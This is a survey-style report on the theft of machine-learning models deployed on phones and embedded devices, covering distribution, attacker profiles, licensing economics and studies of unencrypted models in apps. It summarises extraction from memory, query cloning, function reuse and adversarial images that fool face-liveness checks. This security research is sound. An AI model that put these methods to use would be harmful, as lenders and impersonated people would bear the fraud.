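# Protecting machine-learning models on phones and embedded devices from theft: the methods and the economic case

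## What changes when a trained model runs on someone else's device?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that acquires most of its behaviour from examples. Its developer picks an architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that an input passes through, and then runs a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs suit the task. Those numbers are the weights. In a neural network, the most common kind of model today, a simple layer performs this calculation:

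h = ReLU(Wx + b)

The input x is a list of numbers, W and b hold the weights, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The output h goes into the next layer. A model that recognises faces and one that reads bank cards may share an architecture and differ mainly in W and b, so anyone who has the architecture and the weights has the model.

Inference means running the finished model on a new input, such as a photograph. It takes far less computing than training, so a phone can do it. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular task. Almost all of the expense comes before the finished file exists, and copying the file afterwards costs next to nothing. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a survey of the practical problems of running models on small devices, lists the expenses as specialist labour, days or weeks of computing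 on high-end processors, and the collection and labelling of data.

A cloud provider keeps the model file on its own servers; customers send inputs and get answers back. An on-device model does much the same calculations, but its file is stored on the customer's hardware, which may be a phone, a watch, a security camera or a car. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 earlier works, explains that a developer usually trains the model elsewhere, often on a large server, then compresses it and sends it out to run locally.

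### How a model reaches the device

The simplest way to get a model onto a phone is to include it in the app package, the file that a phone downloads when its owner installs an app. Everyone who installs the app then receives the model. A developer can also have the app download the model later, which keeps the first download small. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 109 that contained the software for running a model but no model, so those apps must download one after installation.

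App stores now handle part of this work. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* lets an Android developer deliver a model with the app, in the background right after installation, or when a feature first needs it. Google allows up to 1.5 GB for each package of models and 4 GB for the whole app. A developer can also send a large model to phones with plenty of memory and a smaller one, or none, to the rest.

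The operating system can also supply the model. On recent Android phones, a system service called AICore runs Google's Gemini Nano on behalf of apps and updates it in the background. According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the phone keeps the old version beside the new one for up to three days in case the update fails. Apple has a similar arrangement. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) traced it on a Mac without opening any model file and found that an app passes its request to a system service, separate processes run the model under a system account, and the app gets only the answer.

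Cameras, sensors and many other embedded devices have no app store. Their makers install the model with the firmware, the device's built-in software, and replace it through firmware updates if they replace it at all.

How a model reaches the device affects how easily it can be stolen. Anyone who downloads an app has its package and everything in it, including any bundled model. Ordinary apps cannot access a model that belongs to the operating system unless the operating system is compromised.

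### Why run it there, and what fits

Companies tend to mention privacy first as a reason to run models on the device. A recording that never leaves the phone cannot leak from a server, and rules in health care and finance often restrict sending data out. Local inference also avoids network delay, which matters for a camera app that follows a moving face and matters more for a car that detects pedestrians. It works offline, and it saves the developer server costs because the model runs on the user's processor and battery.

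Sun and colleagues counted 1,468 apps that ran models on the device, 1,341 that called models on servers, and 182 that did both. The server-based apps mostly used speech and language services, and the researchers found no security-critical uses among them. In contrast, face recognition and liveness detection (checking that the camera is pointed at a live person, not a photograph) commonly ran on the device. The count of server-based apps is a minimum because it covered only three companies' services. Still, the models that guarded bank loans and identity checks in 2020 were largely ones that developers had distributed to the public.

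Memory is the tightest limit on what a device can run. A conventional language model needs all its weights in working memory during inference, and a phone shares that memory among everything running. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who builds mobile models estimates that an app on a phone with 8 GB can rely on about 2 GB before the system is likely to shut it down. Newer phones don't always have more memory; the Pixel 11 Pro has less than the Pixel 10 Pro. Battery life and heat further limit computation.

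Developers respond by storing each weight less precisely. Neural networks traditionally used 32 bits per number, but inference can work well with eight, and researchers have gone down to one. In July 2026 the startup PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a compressed version of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Alibaba. Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple eyes PrismML's on-device AI for the iPhone* that PrismML shrank the model's 27 billion weights from roughly 54 GB to as little as 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone. That is a fall from 16 bits per weight to a little over one.

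Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, a model of 20 billion weights, runs only on the company's most capable chips. The whole model stays in flash storage, where a device keeps its files, and the software loads between 1 and 4 billion weights into working memory depending on the request. Simon measured about 2.0 GiB of memory in use on his Mac shortly after a long request, against about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class. Apple's model came last of the four he tried on mathematics problems. Google's newest small model, Gemini Nano 4, ran on only seven Android phones in August 2026, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*. Any defence that uses extra memory, time or power leaves less for the model on devices where these are already limited.

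### Who has a stake in the file

The model vendor trains the model and sells or licenses it. The app developer builds a product around it and may not have trained any models. Sun and colleagues describe how companies such as SenseTime and Face++ sell ready-made kits for face recognition or document reading, which other companies build into their apps. The platform or device maker controls the hardware and operating system, so it decides which protections the others can use. The user owns the device. The copier wants to take the model without its owner's consent, and may be a competitor, a fraudster or a user with some technical skill.

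One company can hold several of these roles, as Apple does when it ships its own model on its own phones. When the roles are separate, the vendor depends on others to protect its model. Sun and colleagues found one encrypted liveness-detection model in 81 apps, and a copier needs to extract it from only one of them. Vendors also depend on the platform. When the researchers told 12 companies that their models had leaked, five replied, and one of those was waiting for hardware support before it could encrypt its models securely.

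People copy models for two main reasons. Some want to avoid the licence fee or the cost of development, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others want to study a model closely enough to fool it, for instance to get past a face check. In the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half of the defence papers and a quarter of the attack papers deal with theft of the model and its intellectual property. Roughly a third of the attack papers deal with attacks that fool a model, but the reviewers found no defence papers on such attacks.

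### Three ways to take a model

Copying a model means taking its own file or weights from a device. The copier gets a model as accurate as the owner's without paying for training. If the developer shipped a plaintext (unencrypted) model, the copier needs only the app package. If the developer encrypted it, the copier needs the key, or access to the device's memory while the app has the model decrypted for use. Even then, the copied model may not work. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, discusses locked models, which work properly only with a secret key held by the device. One copier may find a locked model useless elsewhere, another may recover usable weights from it, and a third may ignore the file and keep querying the device.

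That last approach leads to cloning by queries, in which the copier feeds the model many inputs, records its answers, and trains a new model on the pairs. The new model's weights differ from the original's, and its architecture may too, but it behaves similarly. According to *TinyMLOps*, it can cost a fraction of what the original cost to train. Encrypting the file doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because the copier uses the model exactly as a customer would.

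A company can run a vendor's software without paying by taking a licence key from another company's app, though this gives it neither the model's weights nor an imitation of the model. A vendor's kit typically checks for a valid licence before it decrypts the model, and Sun and colleagues found that developers usually ship the licence unprotected in the app package. The researchers counted 60 cases in which different companies' apps shared a licence, including one licence that 12 companies used, and they infer a high chance of illegal use. That inference is reasonable, but the count does not prove theft in any single case, since affiliated companies or clients of the same contractor could also share a licence.

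A vendor's exposure to stolen keys depends on the kind of licence it sells. With offline authorisation, the kit runs on any number of devices without contacting anyone, so the vendor cannot tell how many devices use the model or whose they are. With online authorisation, each device must first identify itself to the vendor, which can then count devices and charge for them. A thief with a stolen key can still use up part of a customer's allowance before anyone notices.

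### Four kinds of attacker

How hard it is to copy a model depends on the access the copier starts with. Oesch and colleagues distinguish four profiles, ordered roughly by the access they require. The last column adds what a copier could obtain with each kind of access.

| Profile | What the attacker can do | What may come within reach |
|---|---|---|
| A1, query access | Choose inputs, including what a sensor picks up, and observe the outputs the device gives by design | An imitation made by queries |
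| A2, software control | Control an app, the operating system or a driver outside the device's protected area | Plaintext models, licence files, and models that an app has decrypted into ordinary memory |
| A3, possession of the device | Read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and try to induce some faults | Weights or keys inferred from physical measurements |
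| A4, laboratory access | Also open up the chip's packaging and probe its circuits | Secrets held inside the chip |

The attacker profiles do not form a strict ranking. Some attacks that make a processor miscalculate need only software, not laboratory equipment. An attacker who has the device does not automatically control its trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the device, including the operating system, cannot read. A TEE mainly defends against A2. Its value against A3 varies by chip, and a vendor who relies on it there should be able to name the physical attacks that someone has tested on that chip.

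Oesch and colleagues also want any security claim to state the attacker's budget, meaning the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. This is useful because a defence that withstands an afternoon's attack on one phone may fail against a month's work on ten. They treat corrupted supply chains and stolen signing keys as separate problems.

Moving a model from a server to a device gives someone trying to copy it more access from the start. A stranger using a cloud service has only A1 and must break into the operator's systems to get more. Someone who buys a phone or a camera has A1 and A3 on the day of purchase, and on many devices can also get A2. Starting from roughly that position, Sun and colleagues installed apps on their own test phones and read decrypted models from memory, using methods they describe as unsophisticated.

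### Limiting, revoking and recalling

The operator of a server sees every query. It can count queries for billing, slow down customers who send too many, investigate suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone determined to copy the model may still succeed, but has to send thousands of queries to a company that has good reason to watch for them. When the model runs on a device, the same person can send those queries locally, and *TinyMLOps* concludes that the attempt will probably go undetected.

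Billing is difficult for the same reason. A vendor can easily charge per query when every query passes through its server. A device that works offline would need a prepaid allowance and a counter, but the user controls the hardware that holds the counter. The vendor could ask devices to report their usage, but that reduces the privacy that justified running the model locally, and it fails whenever there is no connection. *TinyMLOps* suggests that devices could look for suspicious query patterns, or alter their answers slightly so that they make poor training data, though no software framework for small devices supported either in 2022.

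Vendors can recover some control by requiring devices to request models, keys and updates from them. In one scheme that Oesch and colleagues describe, a device must prove that it is running approved software before it receives the model or the key to decrypt it. A vendor that loses trust in the device can then refuse the next key or update. But cutting off an uncompromised drone or heart monitor because of a false alarm can do as much harm as an attack.

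Revocation also has no effect on weights that a copier has already extracted. To run a model locally, a device ordinarily needs the weights in usable form during the calculation. Once a copier has read them out, they will run on other hardware with no key, account or connection for the vendor to withdraw. The vendor can train a better model and deny it to the copier, but the old one will keep working. If every device in a product line carries the same model, a copier needs to extract it from only one unit, and an input that fools the stolen copy will also fool the other devices.

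A vendor can still decide which model to send out. Apple runs its most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, only on servers and puts smaller ones on its devices. Computing power probably explains this choice better than fear of theft does, but someone who extracted everything from an iPhone would not have Apple's best model.

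## What is a trained model worth, and to whom?

The value of a model can mean what the owner spent to make it (the production cost) or the income it earns from licence fees or from sales of a product that depends on it. To someone who copies the model, its value is the replacement cost, which is the price of getting something as good by honest means.

The cost of building a model, the income it earns its owner, and the cost of replacing it can differ widely. A company may spend a million dollars on a model that nobody licenses, and a copier gains almost nothing by taking a model when an equivalent is free to download. The owner still has the model after someone copies it, so the owner's potential loss is future income, while the copier's incentive depends on the replacement cost. A model used for security, such as the face check in a loan app, is also valuable to fraudsters. That value depends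 on what the check protects and has little to do with what the model cost to build.

### What a model costs to make

Around 2020, Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of labelling, engineers and computing for an example model trained on Multi-PIE, a research database of more than 750,000 face images.

| Item | Inputs | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 750,000 images at $0.012 each | $9,000 | 1.2% |
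| Engineers | Five for a year, at a median base salary of $145,000 | $725,000 | 93.9% |
| Storage and computing | 305 GB at $0.14 per GB a month; one rented machine at $4.284 an hour, all year | $38,040 | 4.9% |
| Total | | $772,040 | 100% |

Salaries make up 94% of the total, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumption that five engineers worked for a year. Sun and colleagues give no evidence that a face model for a phone needs that much labour. They acknowledge that team size and development time vary, and that their salary figure reflects large AI companies, which may pay more than small ones. With two engineers instead of five, the total falls to $337,040. If one engineer spends three months fine-tuning an existing model, with the same labels and three months of computing, the total is about $55,000.

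Other changes would raise the figure. The estimate uses the lowest labelling price in a range that goes up to $0.84 per item. At that top price, the labels alone would cost $630,000 and the total would be about $1.39 million. The estimate also leaves out the cost of gathering the pictures and all employment costs beyond base salary, such as taxes and benefits. Sun and colleagues call their total conservative, which is fair for the labelling but much less clear for the staffing.

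The age of the computing price hardly matters for a model this small, because the total would fall by only 5% even if the rented machine were free. Staff time matters far more, and a vendor's accounts give some sense of it. ArcSoft, a Chinese company that supplies vision software for phones and cars, spent ¥429.91 million, or 46.58% of its revenue, on research and development in 2025, according to Quartr's *ArcSoft (688088) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Research staff were 61.71% of its employees. But such a team works on many models at once, so the $772,040 estimate, which charges all of a team's salaries to one model, may overstate what that model cost.

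Later writers have stretched the estimate. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on running language models inside secure phone hardware, cites Sun and colleagues for the statement that developing such models may cost millions of dollars. Sun and colleagues do write that costs can reach millions, but their one worked example, for face images, comes to less than one million, and the largest extracted model they list was 20 MB. Large language models may well cost millions to develop, but that study is weak support for the claim.

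### What a model earns

Income is easier to observe, because some vendors publish their prices. Sun and colleagues reported that Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. For a kit that locates points on a face, it charged $10,000 for up to 10,000 devices. Those prices are about six years old. Face++'s *Price Model* page still describes billing by licence period or number of licences but gives no amounts.

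Other vendors do publish prices. Tencent Cloud's *Mobile/Desktop* (2025) and Alibaba Cloud's *Billing of Queen SDK* (2025) list yearly fees per app for camera effects. Neurotechnology's *Prices* covers face verification, and a separate list with the same title (2025) covers speech recognition on the customer's own machines. At the cheap end, Software Advice's *3DiVi Face SDK & API Software Reviews, Demo & Pricing* (2026) lists a face-recognition kit with liveness detection at $1,499 a year.

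| What the customer gets | Price | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ kit, offline, any number of devices | $50,000 to $200,000 a year | Sun and colleagues, about 2020 |
| Face++ facial points, up to 10,000 devices | $10,000 | Sun and colleagues, about 2020 |
| Facial points, one app | $50,000 a year | Tencent Cloud, September 2025 |
| Hand gestures, one app | $80,000 a year | Tencent Cloud, September 2025 |
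| Common hand gestures, one app | $22,000 a year | Alibaba Cloud, May 2025 |
| Background removal, one app | $30,000 a year | Tencent Cloud, September 2025 |
| Background replacement, one app | $22,000 a year | Alibaba Cloud, May 2025 |
| Face verification for 10,000 people | about €4,270, paid once | Neurotechnology, September 2024 |
| Speech recognition, one installation | €1,000 to €50,000 | Neurotechnology, September 2025 |
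| Face recognition with liveness detection | $1,499 a year | Software Advice, 2026 |

The face-verification figure combines a €1,390 kit, which includes the first 1,000 registrations, with 9,000 more at €0.32 each. Because the vendors and products differ, the table cannot show whether prices have risen or fallen since 2020. It shows that some sellers still charge five-figure yearly fees and that prices for similar functions vary widely. Tencent's gesture model costs more than three times as much as Alibaba's basic one, though Tencent's also tracks 31 points on the hand. These are list prices, and large customers may well negotiate.

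Besides the weights, a licence fee usually covers permission to use them, and often updates and support. Tencent's features stop working when a yearly licence lapses, so someone who has copied the underlying model avoids the renewal fees but misses the improvements. Neurotechnology normally counts each registration through a licensing service that prevents copying. Neurotechnology's *Licensing Model* also describes an enterprise licence without that protection, limited to a particular territory, market segment or project, at a price set in the contract. The company is therefore willing, with some customers, to rely on a contract instead of copy protection.

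A vendor's total revenue is much larger than any of these fees. ArcSoft's *2025 Annual Report Summary* (2026) describes the business as licensing algorithms and supplying complete systems. Quartr reports that ArcSoft's 2025 revenue was ¥922.97 million, of which ¥715.07 million came from mobile devices. A leaked file would not put all of that revenue at risk, because a manufacturer that ships a vendor's software in millions of phones needs support for each new camera and would struggle to hide a switch to a stolen copy. Small app companies are more plausible customers for a leaked model, and they pay less.

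Sun and colleagues argue that vendors will lose customers when their models leak, because rivals who save on development can charge less. In their main example, SenseTime, they found eight text-reading models, each used by 21 apps on average. They valued the loss of one customer at $10,000 or more, based on Face++'s price. At $10,000 each, losing all 21 apps that use one model would cost SenseTime $210,000. They also report that SenseTime had $750 million in revenue in 2019 and more than 700 customers and partners. That is roughly $1 million each, so $10,000 may be far too low for a typical customer.

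Both figures come from hypothetical scenarios. Sun and colleagues do not name any customer who left a vendor because of a leak or compare any vendor's sales before and after one. A vendor also loses a sale to copying only if the copier would otherwise have paid, and a student who takes a gesture model for a hobby project would not have paid $80,000 for it.

### What a copier would otherwise pay

A copier's saving cannot exceed the price of the cheapest honest alternative that is good enough. In symbols:

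G = min(L, B, A) − C

Here G is the copier's gain, L is the licence fee for as long as the copier needs the model, B is the cost of building one from scratch, A is the cost of adapting a free one, and C is the cost of extracting the copy and getting it to work, including any legal risk. Suppose an app needs gesture recognition for three years. Tencent's kit would cost $240,000 at list price, and Alibaba's basic one $66,000. If Alibaba's is good enough, a copier who takes Tencent's model saves at most $66,000. If one engineer can adapt a free model for the $55,000 worked out above, the most the copier can save falls to that amount.

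C can be small. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an experiment in which an automated tool reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. So for many models, the gain depends mostly on how good the free alternatives are.

Google and others were giving away models for phones well before small language models arrived, and app developers used them heavily. In *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), Huang, Hu and Chen searched 62,822 Android apps and extracted 267 models in Google's mobile format. Of these, 182 were unmodified models from a free Google kit. Among the other 85, 43 had an architecture more than 80% similar to that of a model in Google's public catalogue, though elsewhere the paper puts the share at 61%. A similar architecture does not prove that the weights were copied, since a developer can train a public design from scratch. Only six of the 43 kept more than 95% of the public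 weights.

A second count gave a similar result. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) found 1,345 models in 394 apps, and 1,120 of the models were Google's stock models for detecting faces, barcodes and text. 280 of the apps contained only these stock models, and another 53 contained a fine-tuned version of a public model. In the remaining 61 apps, about 15% of the total, the researchers matched no models to the public catalogue other than Google's stock models.

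*Smart at what cost?* (2021) examined 16,653 popular apps on Google Play and extracted 1,666 models, of which only 318 were distinct. Of the distinct models, 9% shared at least a fifth of their weights with another. Huang and Chen found a much higher proportion, probably because this study compared app models with one another rather than with a public catalogue. Its comparison would miss a public model that only one app had adapted.

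All three counts are at least four years old and cover only Android. More recent evidence concerns different things but supports the same conclusion. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) found pre-trained models in 1,209 of the systems it examined, roughly 40%. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) counted 320 model files on a single iPhone, all supplied with Apple's software. A developer who can use the operating system for a common task has less reason to license or steal a model for it.

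This makes theft less serious for most of the files in those studies. For example, Google gives its stock face detector to anyone who asks, so someone who copies it out of an app has taken something they could have had for free. Surveys that count unprotected models, which the next section covers, therefore include many whose theft would lose nobody money.

### What free models leave scarce

Companies cannot always legally sell a model they downloaded for free. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 65.0% of the models and 74.7% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, have no recognisable licence tag. The paper also traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found licences that appeared or changed along the way. The developer of an app at the end of such a chain can face a demand to remove or relicense the model. A company that needs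 a clear legal position may therefore pay a vendor for a model that performs no better than a free one.

Private data is hard to replace. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a mental-health app that runs three models on the user's phone, built from free models in Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen families. The developers fine-tuned each one on conversations between psychiatrists and patients, then compressed it to between 1 and 2 GB. Anyone can download the free models, but very few people can lawfully collect the conversations. The owner's valuable asset is therefore the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the free ones.

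That difference can occupy a small part of the file. *Smart at what cost?* found that 4.2% of the distinct models differed from another model in at most three layers. The owner of such a model needs to keep those layers secret and gains little from hiding the rest.

Models for specialist tasks also hold their value because the data for them is rare. Huang and Chen tried to fool the 53 apps that used fine-tuned models and failed on 15, partly because they could not find enough images for unusual tasks such as recognising prostate cancer. A competitor building the same model from scratch would face the same shortage, so copying it would save more. Text and speech models also looked scarce in 2021, when Huang and colleagues found no close public match for any in the apps they studied, but free language models small enough for phones have since removed much of that advantage for general text.

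Fitting a model to particular hardware takes work that a free download does not include. *Smart at what cost?* found no app in 2021 that shipped different models to different phones, although doing so can improve speed and battery life. PrismML's compressed Bonsai 27B is a recent example of the value of this work. Because the underlying Qwen model is free, the startup's advantage lies in the compression method. Constantin reports that the California Institute of Technology owns the patents and licenses them only to PrismML, which raised $16.25 million in March 2026, and that Apple is among the companies evaluating the technology. Someone who copied the compressed file would get a useful model but not the method for compressing others.

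Even an ordinary app needs some of this work. *Less Is More* (2026) follows the development of Palabrita, an Android word game that runs a small language model on the phone. The developer recorded 204 code changes over five days, and about 90 of them concerned the model. Problems included a 600 MB model that kept adding formatting marks the app could not use. For a developer with modest needs, those five days are a more realistic measure of the work required without a vendor than the five engineer-years in the $772,040 estimate.

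### What a copied model is worth to a fraudster

Free alternatives do not reduce a model's value to someone trying to get past it. Sun and colleagues extracted a liveness-detection model of only 160 KB from an app with 300 million downloads. A competitor might replace that model cheaply, but a fraudster needs that particular one to test altered images in private before trying one on the real service.

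The apps that rely on these checks handle money and medical records. Sun and colleagues found liveness detection in 872 apps, 59% of those that ran models on the device, and counted more than 100 banking and loan apps. In the loan apps, the customer records a short video, a model compares the face with the photograph on an identity card, and the app sets a credit limit and an interest rate. Someone who defeats the check could borrow in another person's name. The lender may lose the money, and the impersonated person has to dispute the debt. The researchers also found six medical apps, with more than nine million downloads in total, that may use such models to verify patients. They describe what a thief could do but report no actual fraud committed with a copied model.

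A vendor earns very little from each liveness check. Neurotechnology, whose software runs on the customer's device, charges between €0.03 and €0.35 for a separate liveness check. At the top price, the vendor would need to sell nearly 2,900 checks to bring in €1,000, and a single fraudulent loan could exceed that. Hosted services charge more, but their fees are also small compared with the possible loss. iProov (2026) quotes British public bodies £0.20 to £0.91 per face check. A vendor that considers only its own lost fees will spend too little on protection, unless its contracts make it liable for fraud or it fears for its reputation. Lenders do pay for extra security when vendors offer it. Alibaba Cloud's *Pricing* (2025) lists an online identity check at $1.20 and charges another $0.80 to detect AI-generated faces.

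Shared models, like the liveness detector used by 81 apps, spread the harm further. This also happens across a single company's products. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* found identical copies of one text model on three Apple platforms, and text altered with invisible characters produced exactly the same results on each.

Keeping the weights secret removes only part of this risk when the model was adapted from a public one. Huang and colleagues attacked ten apps with altered images, which they made using only the public model each app's model was adapted from. The images fooled the apps 23% of the time on average, against 7% when the researchers started from a randomly chosen public model. The attack worked more often on models that were closer to their public originals (a correlation of 0.93, though across only ten models). The researchers advise developers to change both the structure and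 the weights of a public model as much as possible, but doing so gives up some of the saving that made the public model attractive.

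## How many deployed models can be copied, and how many have been?

Researchers download apps in bulk and check whether they can read the model files inside. This lets them estimate how many models could be copied, but not how many have been.

### Models that anyone can read

Xu and colleagues ran the first large survey in 2019, on 16,500 popular apps from Google Play. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of research on copying on-device models, report that Xu's survey found 211 models, of which developers had obfuscated 39.2% and encrypted 19.2%. *TensorShield* (2025), a paper on secure hardware, cites Xu's survey for the finding that 87.7% of the models were convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. Obfuscation can make a model harder to understand, but Sun and colleagues point out that it does not stop anyone from running a copy. On that view, the roughly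 four in five models that were not encrypted were open to copying.

Sun and colleagues widened the search to three stores, taking 12,711 apps from Google Play and, from two Chinese stores, 2,192 from Tencent My App and 31,850 from 360 Mobile Assistant. To decide whether a model file was encrypted, they measured its entropy, a score from 0 to 8 for how random its bytes look. Encrypted files score almost exactly 8 and ordinary model files usually score between 3.5 and 7.5, so they set the threshold at 7.99. Of the 1,468 apps that ran models on the device, 602 (41%) encrypted none of them. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65% (the paper prints 77%).

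The 41% depends heavily on the mix of stores. 360 Mobile Assistant supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps, and 66% of its apps protected their models. On Google Play only 47 of 178 did, so a survey of that store alone would have found that about three-quarters of apps left their models unprotected.

Protection also varied with the software that ran the model. More than 79% of apps built on SenseTime's software had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of those built on TensorFlow, Google's free toolkit. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference partly to some vendors including encryption in their software.

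Nayan and colleagues later applied the same detection method to about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 models, but only about 3,000 distinct ones, because many apps carry the same file. Readable files made up 48.81% of all the models but only 33.83% of the distinct ones. Widely copied models were therefore more often readable than rare ones, which fits the earlier finding that many of the models in apps are Google's free stock models.

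The share of models that were readable fell from 65% in the earlier study to 49% in the study by Nayan and colleagues. This may not be a real improvement, because the two collections differ in stores and software, and the readable share rose between 2020 and 2023 within the newer collection. Nayan and colleagues call their result consistent with the earlier study, where the unprotected share ranged from 34% to 76% across the three stores, but that range is a share of apps and their result is a share of models.

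Two other surveys found far less encryption. For *DeMistify* (2024), Ren, Zuo and colleagues screened 427,471 free apps that were on Google Play in September 2021. Their software flagged 2,207 as running models on the device. One person then installed and checked each, discarding those that crashed or had no such feature. The remaining 1,511 apps held 15,435 models. Developers had encrypted 2% of these and stored 37% in custom formats that common software could not open. The other 61% were in plaintext.

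For *THEMIS*, a 2025 paper on watermarking, Huang, Zhang and colleagues started with 63,121 Google Play apps and found 403 containing models in Google's mobile format. Those apps held 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. They searched for files with the format's usual names, so they would have missed encrypted models under other names. Huang and Chen, who both co-wrote *THEMIS*, also reported exactly 1,345 models in a 2022 paper, so the collection is probably much the same one and older than the 2025 date suggests.

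| Study | Apps screened | Models found | Share not encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500, by 2019 | 211 | 81% |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753, about 2020 | 6,522 | 65% |
| Ren and colleagues | 427,471, September 2021 | 15,435 | 98% |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 210,000, from 2020 on | about 16,500 | 49% |
| Huang and colleagues, *THEMIS* | 63,121, published 2025 | 1,366 | 98% |

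The estimates differ partly because the teams defined encryption differently. Xu and colleagues treated a model as encrypted if standard software could not open it. Sun and colleagues objected that standard software also cannot open unencrypted models in unusual file formats. Applied to the models that Ren and colleagues collected, Xu's 2019 rule would class 39% as encrypted and the entropy rule only 2%. The choice of app stores also matters, as the gap between Google Play and the Chinese stores shows. These two factors do not explain the whole spread, because Ren and colleagues used the entropy rule on Google Play apps and found encrypted models in 5.62% of them, while Sun and colleagues had found 26% in the same store about a year earlier.

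The detectors also make mistakes. In their own check, Sun and colleagues found three wrongly flagged apps in a sample of 100. When Ren and colleagues tested the same detector on 304 hand-labelled apps, it flagged 13.8% of those that ran no models. In one case it matched "RNN", the abbreviation for a type of neural network, inside the word "PatternNode". Nayan and colleagues also used this detector, so their totals are probably somewhat inflated, though it is less clear whether the errors raise or lower the encrypted share.

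### How often encryption fails

Sun and colleagues tried to read decrypted models from memory in 82 apps. They chose 23 at random from the 47 Google Play apps with encrypted models, and picked 59 from the Chinese stores for popularity and variety. They never got the model to run in 53 of the apps, partly because some required a phone number from a particular region and many loan and banking apps required a local bank account. The model ran in the other 29, and they recovered it from 18 of those.

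That is 62% of the apps in which the model ran (the paper gives 66%), or 22% of the apps they tried. The more useful figure depends on who is copying. Researchers in Boston could not open an account at a Chinese bank, but a fraudster who wants to defeat that bank's face check very likely already has one, so 62% is closer to the truth for the fraudster.

The recovered models included valuable ones. SenseTime had supplied 16 of the models that ran, and the researchers recovered 11 of those. One loan app had encrypted its models, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again, but the researchers still recovered the models in readable form.

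Nayan and colleagues, however, ran the earlier study's extraction software on ten encrypted models and recovered no complete, useful model. They blame several of the obstacles that the earlier team had met, such as apps that required a bank account or resisted the analysis software. They also found that the extraction software had difficulty detecting where a model began and ended in memory.

Chance is a possible but weak explanation. At the earlier team's 22% success rate across all its apps, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twelve. At the 39% rate that team achieved on its random sample from Google Play (9 of 23), it would happen about one time in 140. The extraction software was probably out of date, because it looked for a few known file formats and app developers had since moved to newer ones.

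The teams also set different standards for success. Sun and colleagues accepted a recovered file if standard software could read it and its size matched the encrypted original. Nayan and colleagues required a complete, usable model. The *THEMIS* team loaded each recovered model and ran it on random inputs, and by that standard the older method worked on only 7 of the team's 21 encrypted models. Some of the files it produced lacked the descriptions of inputs and outputs that an app needs to run the model. In other cases the software did not recognise how the app decrypted the model, so it captured nothing valid. After the team added a step to recover the missing descriptions, the total rose to 19 of 21.

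| Study | Protected models or apps tried | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 82 (29 ran) | 18 | A readable file of the right size |
| Nayan and colleagues | 10 | 0 | A useful, complete model |
| Huang and colleagues, *THEMIS*, older method | 21 | 7 | A model that loads and runs |
| Huang and colleagues, *THEMIS*, improved method | 21 | 19 | A model that loads and runs |

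So the 2024 failure had more to do with one ageing piece of software than with the strength of the encryption, though it does show that copying an encrypted model can take real work. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, another survey with the same short title, distinguish reaching a model from rebuilding a complete copy that works elsewhere. They describe theft as "far from trivial" when a developer uses custom encryption or unusual software.

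Roughly 2,000 of the distinct models Nayan and colleagues collected were unreadable, and only 27 of these were in the two formats that the extraction software could handle. No one has measured how hard the rest would be to recover. The recovery rates above all come from a small part of the market, where models are fairly easy to recover.

Nayan and colleagues note that someone who copies a complete model still has to work out what input it expects and what its outputs mean. This is easy for a card-reading model in a popular format and harder for an undocumented model. Sun and colleagues, however, estimated that over 81% of the apps in their study contained models that a copier could use directly.

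### Using a model without taking it

An attacker can also use a model without extracting it from the app. Ren and colleagues built software that finds the functions an app uses to run its model, then calls them with the attacker's own inputs on a phone the attacker controls. Vendors' licence checks did not prevent this, because they usually ran as part of the same functions and the app still held a valid licence. The researchers counted an app as reusable only if the results matched what the app normally produced. This is the experiment mentioned earlier, which succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 apps.

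Custom file formats gave no protection against the software. It reused the models in 940 of the 1,025 apps with such formats (92%), compared with 274 of 401 with plaintext models (68%) and 38 of 85 with encrypted ones (45%). The software doesn't need to interpret the model file, so these differences probably have more to do with how each app's code was written than with the protection on the file. The researchers examined 50 of the failures and traced most of them to shortcomings in their analysis software, so better software would probably raise the rate. But they excluded heavily hardened apps that standard tools could not unpack, and apps that fetch their models from a server.

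The attacker in this case gets the model's answers but not its weights. A rival cannot build the model into its own product this way, although Ren and colleagues suggest that someone could run the app on a server and give away or sell its answers. An attacker can also use the unlimited free answers to train an imitation of the model. In one test, the researchers put face photographs through an app's smile detector and trained imitations on the answers. They then altered images to fool the imitations and tried them on the original. The altered images fooled the original 11% of the time when the imitations were trained on 3,000 images, and 42% of the time with 24,000. The smile detector came from one of Google's ready-made kits, so the test demonstrated the method without exposing a valuable secret.

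### One copy opens many apps

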